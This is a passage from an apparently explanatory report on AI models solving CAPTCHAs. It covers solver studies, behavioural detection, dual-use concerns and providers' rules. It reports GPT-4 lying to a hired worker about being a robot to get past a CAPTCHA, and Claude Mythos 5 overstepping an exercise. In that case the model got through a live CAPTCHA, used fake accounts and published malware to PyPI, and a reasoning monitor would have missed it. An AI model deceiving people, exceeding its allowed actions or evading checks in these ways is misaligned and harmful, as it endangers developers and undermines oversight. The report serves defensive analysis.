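Attackers can use simpler software on some puzzles that language models still struggle with. Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, studied puzzles from darknet sites, including one where the visitor rotates the centre of a picture until it matches the surrounding ring. A conventional image-processing script solved all ten examples in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven, at 67 seconds each, and the other models did no better than chance. Every model improved when it could choose from eight pictures that had already been rotated, so the models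 had more trouble predicting how the picture would look when rotated than recognising the right result.

The script works because the edges of the two parts line up, so it would not solve the Arkose puzzles in which an animal has to face the same way as a finger. Ten examples are also very few. But the study exposes a problem with the third proposal, because a website needs a task that is hard for all available software, including any tools a model can call.

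### Alternatives to puzzles

Behavioural detection judges whether a visitor is human from signals such as mouse movement and browser data. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 uses such signals to score each visitor without showing a puzzle. Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser and makes it do a small computation. Results from Song and colleagues suggest that a general model's actions can reveal it even when its answer is right.

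This kind of detection has limits too. A blog post from the United Nations University describes freely available software that can make an automated browser look like a person's. Fortune (2026) points out that detectors can count only the automated traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern, so their statistics leave out the most convincing bots.

One of the main comparisons of bot detection products comes from a vendor, Roundtable. Its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five products, including reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile and Roundtable's own Proof of Human. Roundtable chose the tests and has a commercial interest in the result, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

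The main drawback of behavioural detection for users is the loss of privacy. People who block tracking may also look suspicious. Fehrensen and Hubler found that darknet sites often rely on plain puzzles because many of their visitors turn off JavaScript, the browser code that much of this tracking depends on.

With device attestation, a phone or computer uses a built-in key to sign a statement that its hardware and software are genuine, and the website checks the signature. This takes no effort from the user, but a program can pass the check by operating a genuine phone. Attestation can also shut out people with old or modified devices, and it lets manufacturers decide which devices count as genuine.

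Some automated visitors are welcome, such as an AI agent that books a ticket for its user. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* announces support for a draft internet standard that gives agents cryptographic identities. An agent signs its requests, so a website can recognise it and decide whether to let it in. This helps agents that identify themselves, but it does not expose a program that poses as a person and signs nothing. The burden falls on people whose agents a website does not recognise or chooses to refuse.

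Proof of personhood would give each person a credential showing that they are a real and unique human, ideally without revealing who they are. Issuing it requires checking something such as an identity document or a biometric scan. The anonymous explainer *Proof of Personhood* objects that checks based on an ID and a selfie collect more information than proving personhood requires, and that AI can now pass them. People without documents could lose access to websites. Others could sell the use of their credentials, just as workers at CAPTCHA-solving services now sell their answers.

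## Solving CAPTCHAs as a dual-use ability of general models

Websites can defend against automated solving, but the companies that provide general models could also stop their models from solving CAPTCHAs. This is difficult because the ability is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

### Why the ability is hard to withhold

Oedipus uses an unmodified multimodal model to solve the puzzle. The model finds the cylinders in a picture or identifies which way a letter faces, and Oedipus arranges these steps in a useful order. A model needs the same abilities to describe a photograph to a blind person or to check that a machine part is the right way round, so a company could not remove them without making the model worse at ordinary work with pictures.

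Oedipus gave the model no new skill, but anyone with the method could get much better results from the model, as the independent rebuild confirmed.

A provider could still instruct its model to refuse any CAPTCHA it recognises, but this would also block legitimate uses. A blind person may need help with a picture puzzle to open an account, a company may want to test whether software can get past its own CAPTCHA, and an AI agent may encounter a puzzle while booking a ticket for its user. The same ability also lets a spammer open email accounts or a scraper keep copying pages.

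Fake accounts also let one program look like several people. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports a case disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The puzzle looks the same in all these cases, so a provider has to judge the request by other signs. The most useful is probably the number of puzzles, because a spammer needs to solve thousands while a blind user meets only a few. But there is little evidence that providers were watching for high volumes. Deng and colleagues ran about 20,000 trials on commercial models from three companies for their main evaluation, and they mention no intervention by any of the companies.

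### Solving services and hired workers

Attackers could already buy CAPTCHA answers from solving services, which were faster than Oedipus and usually cheaper. Oedipus therefore offered little new to someone who wanted fake accounts in bulk.

The objection that attackers can already use solving services is weaker for AI agents that can operate a browser. An attacker who uses a solving service has to find it, pay it and connect it to other software. An agent that can solve puzzles itself needs no such service, so a person with no technical knowledge could ask it to open fifty accounts.

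Human workers may also become suspicious. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit studying whether the model could act autonomously. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker then supplied the answer.

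The researchers gave GPT-4 hints and operated the browser for it, so the test does not show that the model could have arranged this alone. The lie worked because poor eyesight is a good reason to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, but a good reason is not proof that the request is honest. A model that hears the same explanation from a user has, like the worker, little way to tell whether it is true.

### Refusals and the providers' rules

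The models used in Oedipus seldom refused to solve a puzzle. Neither version of Gemini refused any, nor did miniGPT-4. GPT-4V and GPT-4o refused fewer than 10% of the rotation puzzles and none of the others. Claude 3.7 refused more often, though inconsistently, and mainly on rotation puzzles.

Deng and colleagues give no refusal rate for Claude and don't say whether refusals count as failures in their success rates. Either way, refusals gave little protection, because Claude still scored highest of the six models, both overall and on rotation puzzles.

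The refusals typically came when a model recognised the task as CAPTCHA solving and treated it as a possible safety violation. This may explain why they were concentrated in one family of CAPTCHAs. Turning an animal to face a pointing finger is rarely asked for outside a CAPTCHA, while a question about cones and cylinders could come from a school exercise.

A model that always refused to solve CAPTCHAs would block blind users as well as spammers, but the spammers could still go to a solving service or another model. Deng and colleagues point out in their 2024 preprint that people can also run Oedipus with a model on their own computer, where no provider can enforce rules. The only such model they tested, miniGPT-4, did badly, but a better open model would remove that limit.

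Deng and colleagues also say in the conference paper that OpenAI used to prohibit solving CAPTCHAs with its models but had dropped the ban by April 2025, and that Google and Anthropic had no explicit prohibition.

This is thin evidence for a trend. The paper describes a change at only one company, since Google and Anthropic may never have had a ban. For Google, it cites the guidelines for the Gemini app, but the researchers used Gemini through Google's developer service. For Anthropic, it cites an announcement about a policy update. A provider can also ban spam and fraud without mentioning CAPTCHAs, so the lack of an explicit ban on solving them does not make every use acceptable.

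Companies were more cautious with their browser agents in 2025. In January, OpenAI launched Operator, which was designed to hand control to the user at a CAPTCHA. In October, Google announced Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for operating browsers, and listed bypassing CAPTCHAs among the high-risk actions that developers could stop it from completing on its own. Handing over the puzzle works well when the user is present and can see it, but it does not help a blind user, and an unattended agent has to stop and wait.

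### What the researchers published

Deng and colleagues could not control how others used the models, but they limited how much of their method they shared. They published a set of puzzles and a partial version of Oedipus that describes each puzzle's solution in ordinary words but does not enter it on a website. They offer the complete code, 1,554 lines of Python in the version they evaluated, only on request. They say this is to avoid misuse, but they do not explain who may have the code or how they vet requests. They also withheld the names of the two solving services.

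These precautions probably make little difference to a capable attacker. The preprint mentions only briefly that software could enter the answers on a website. The conference paper describes how the researchers automated that step, which they left out of the public version. *VIPER Strike* also rebuilt the solving method for its own tests, so a skilled programmer could probably do the same without the original code.

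In the 2024 preprint, Deng and colleagues wrote that they had "proactively communicated our discoveries to the companies involved in CAPTCHA development." The ethics statement in the conference version leaves this out. The contact may still have happened, but the preprint's statement gives no date, names no company and reports no response, so readers can't tell whether the vendors had time to act before the method became public.

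Early warning matters because replacing a weak puzzle type takes longer than fixing a software bug. A vendor has to design a new puzzle and check that people can solve it. Deng and colleagues say that LinkedIn, TikTok and Twitter had adopted reasoning CAPTCHAs, so the result mattered to large websites. The paper proposed defences, but they were largely untested.

There is still a good case for publishing the study. Website operators were paying for these puzzles and needed to know that a general model could solve most of them. Solving services already sold answers without disclosing their techniques, so withholding the study would have kept more from defenders than from attackers. Von Ahn and colleagues had also designed CAPTCHAs on the assumption that attackers know how the test works. Given the prices and speeds in the study, publication probably helped attackers very little at the time.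 But the authors could have left out the description of how to enter answers automatically, since the main findings did not depend on it.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a live CAPTCHA

Withholding code matters less once a model can write its own solver. In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to register an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Mythos 5 is the restricted model whose expired puzzle Schneier described.

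The model was doing a cybersecurity exercise. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the real internet. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, which required an account.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the transcript Anthropic released. Pages 45 to 140 describe the model's work on a CAPTCHA solver. It had trouble seeing the images, interpreting them and clicking on the right ones. When it finally got through, it found that it needed an email address to verify the account and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't get a phone number but found another email provider. It met the CAPTCHA again when it tried to log back in, and pages 480 to 505 cover more failed attempts.

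Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, says the transcript is 1,022 pages long and describes the model as stumped. The model was stumped for long stretches, but it eventually got past the CAPTCHA and uploaded the package.

Registration and login took up a large part of the effort. In Anthropic's timeline, the model had decided to upload the package by action 69 and published it somewhere between actions 1,395 and 1,450, out of 1,881. The CAPTCHA caused only some of the delay, because the model also spent hundreds of actions looking for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for one.

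These difficulties contrast with the benchmark scores. An older Claude model had solved most of the puzzles on the simulated pages that Song and colleagues built. Many benchmarks are easier still, because the model only has to answer from a picture. A high score on those benchmarks is little evidence that a model can handle the other steps on a live site, where it has to find the puzzle, get a clear view of it, respond before it expires and then complete whatever the site requires next. In an account that Schneier quotes, Mythos 5 at one point failed to detect that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, and later could not determine why the site was rejecting its answers.

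A single run can't give a success rate for live sites, though. The exercise tested hacking skills, so the model may have had worse tools for viewing and clicking than a browser agent. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game that parodies CAPTCHAs. Both reports could be accurate, because a game has no user accounts to protect and its makers have no reason to keep bots out.

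A delay this long would make it expensive to open thousands of accounts on a website, but it did not stop an agent that needed only one. PyPI had a second defence, which removed the package within about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

PyPI's bot protection also gave the model a clue that it was on the real internet. The model wrote that the protection "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

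The incident also bears on where safeguards belong. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had its normal safety training but ran without the extra filters that protect public models. Its training did not stop it from solving a CAPTCHA to get an account for spreading malware. Anthropic later tested its filters for detecting cyberattacks and found that those on Claude Fable 5, a related public model, would have blocked the incident.

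Such filters look for harmful activity, so they can avoid interfering with the blind user and the ticket-booking agent. But it can also be hard to tell what a model is actually doing. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that the monitor would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated.
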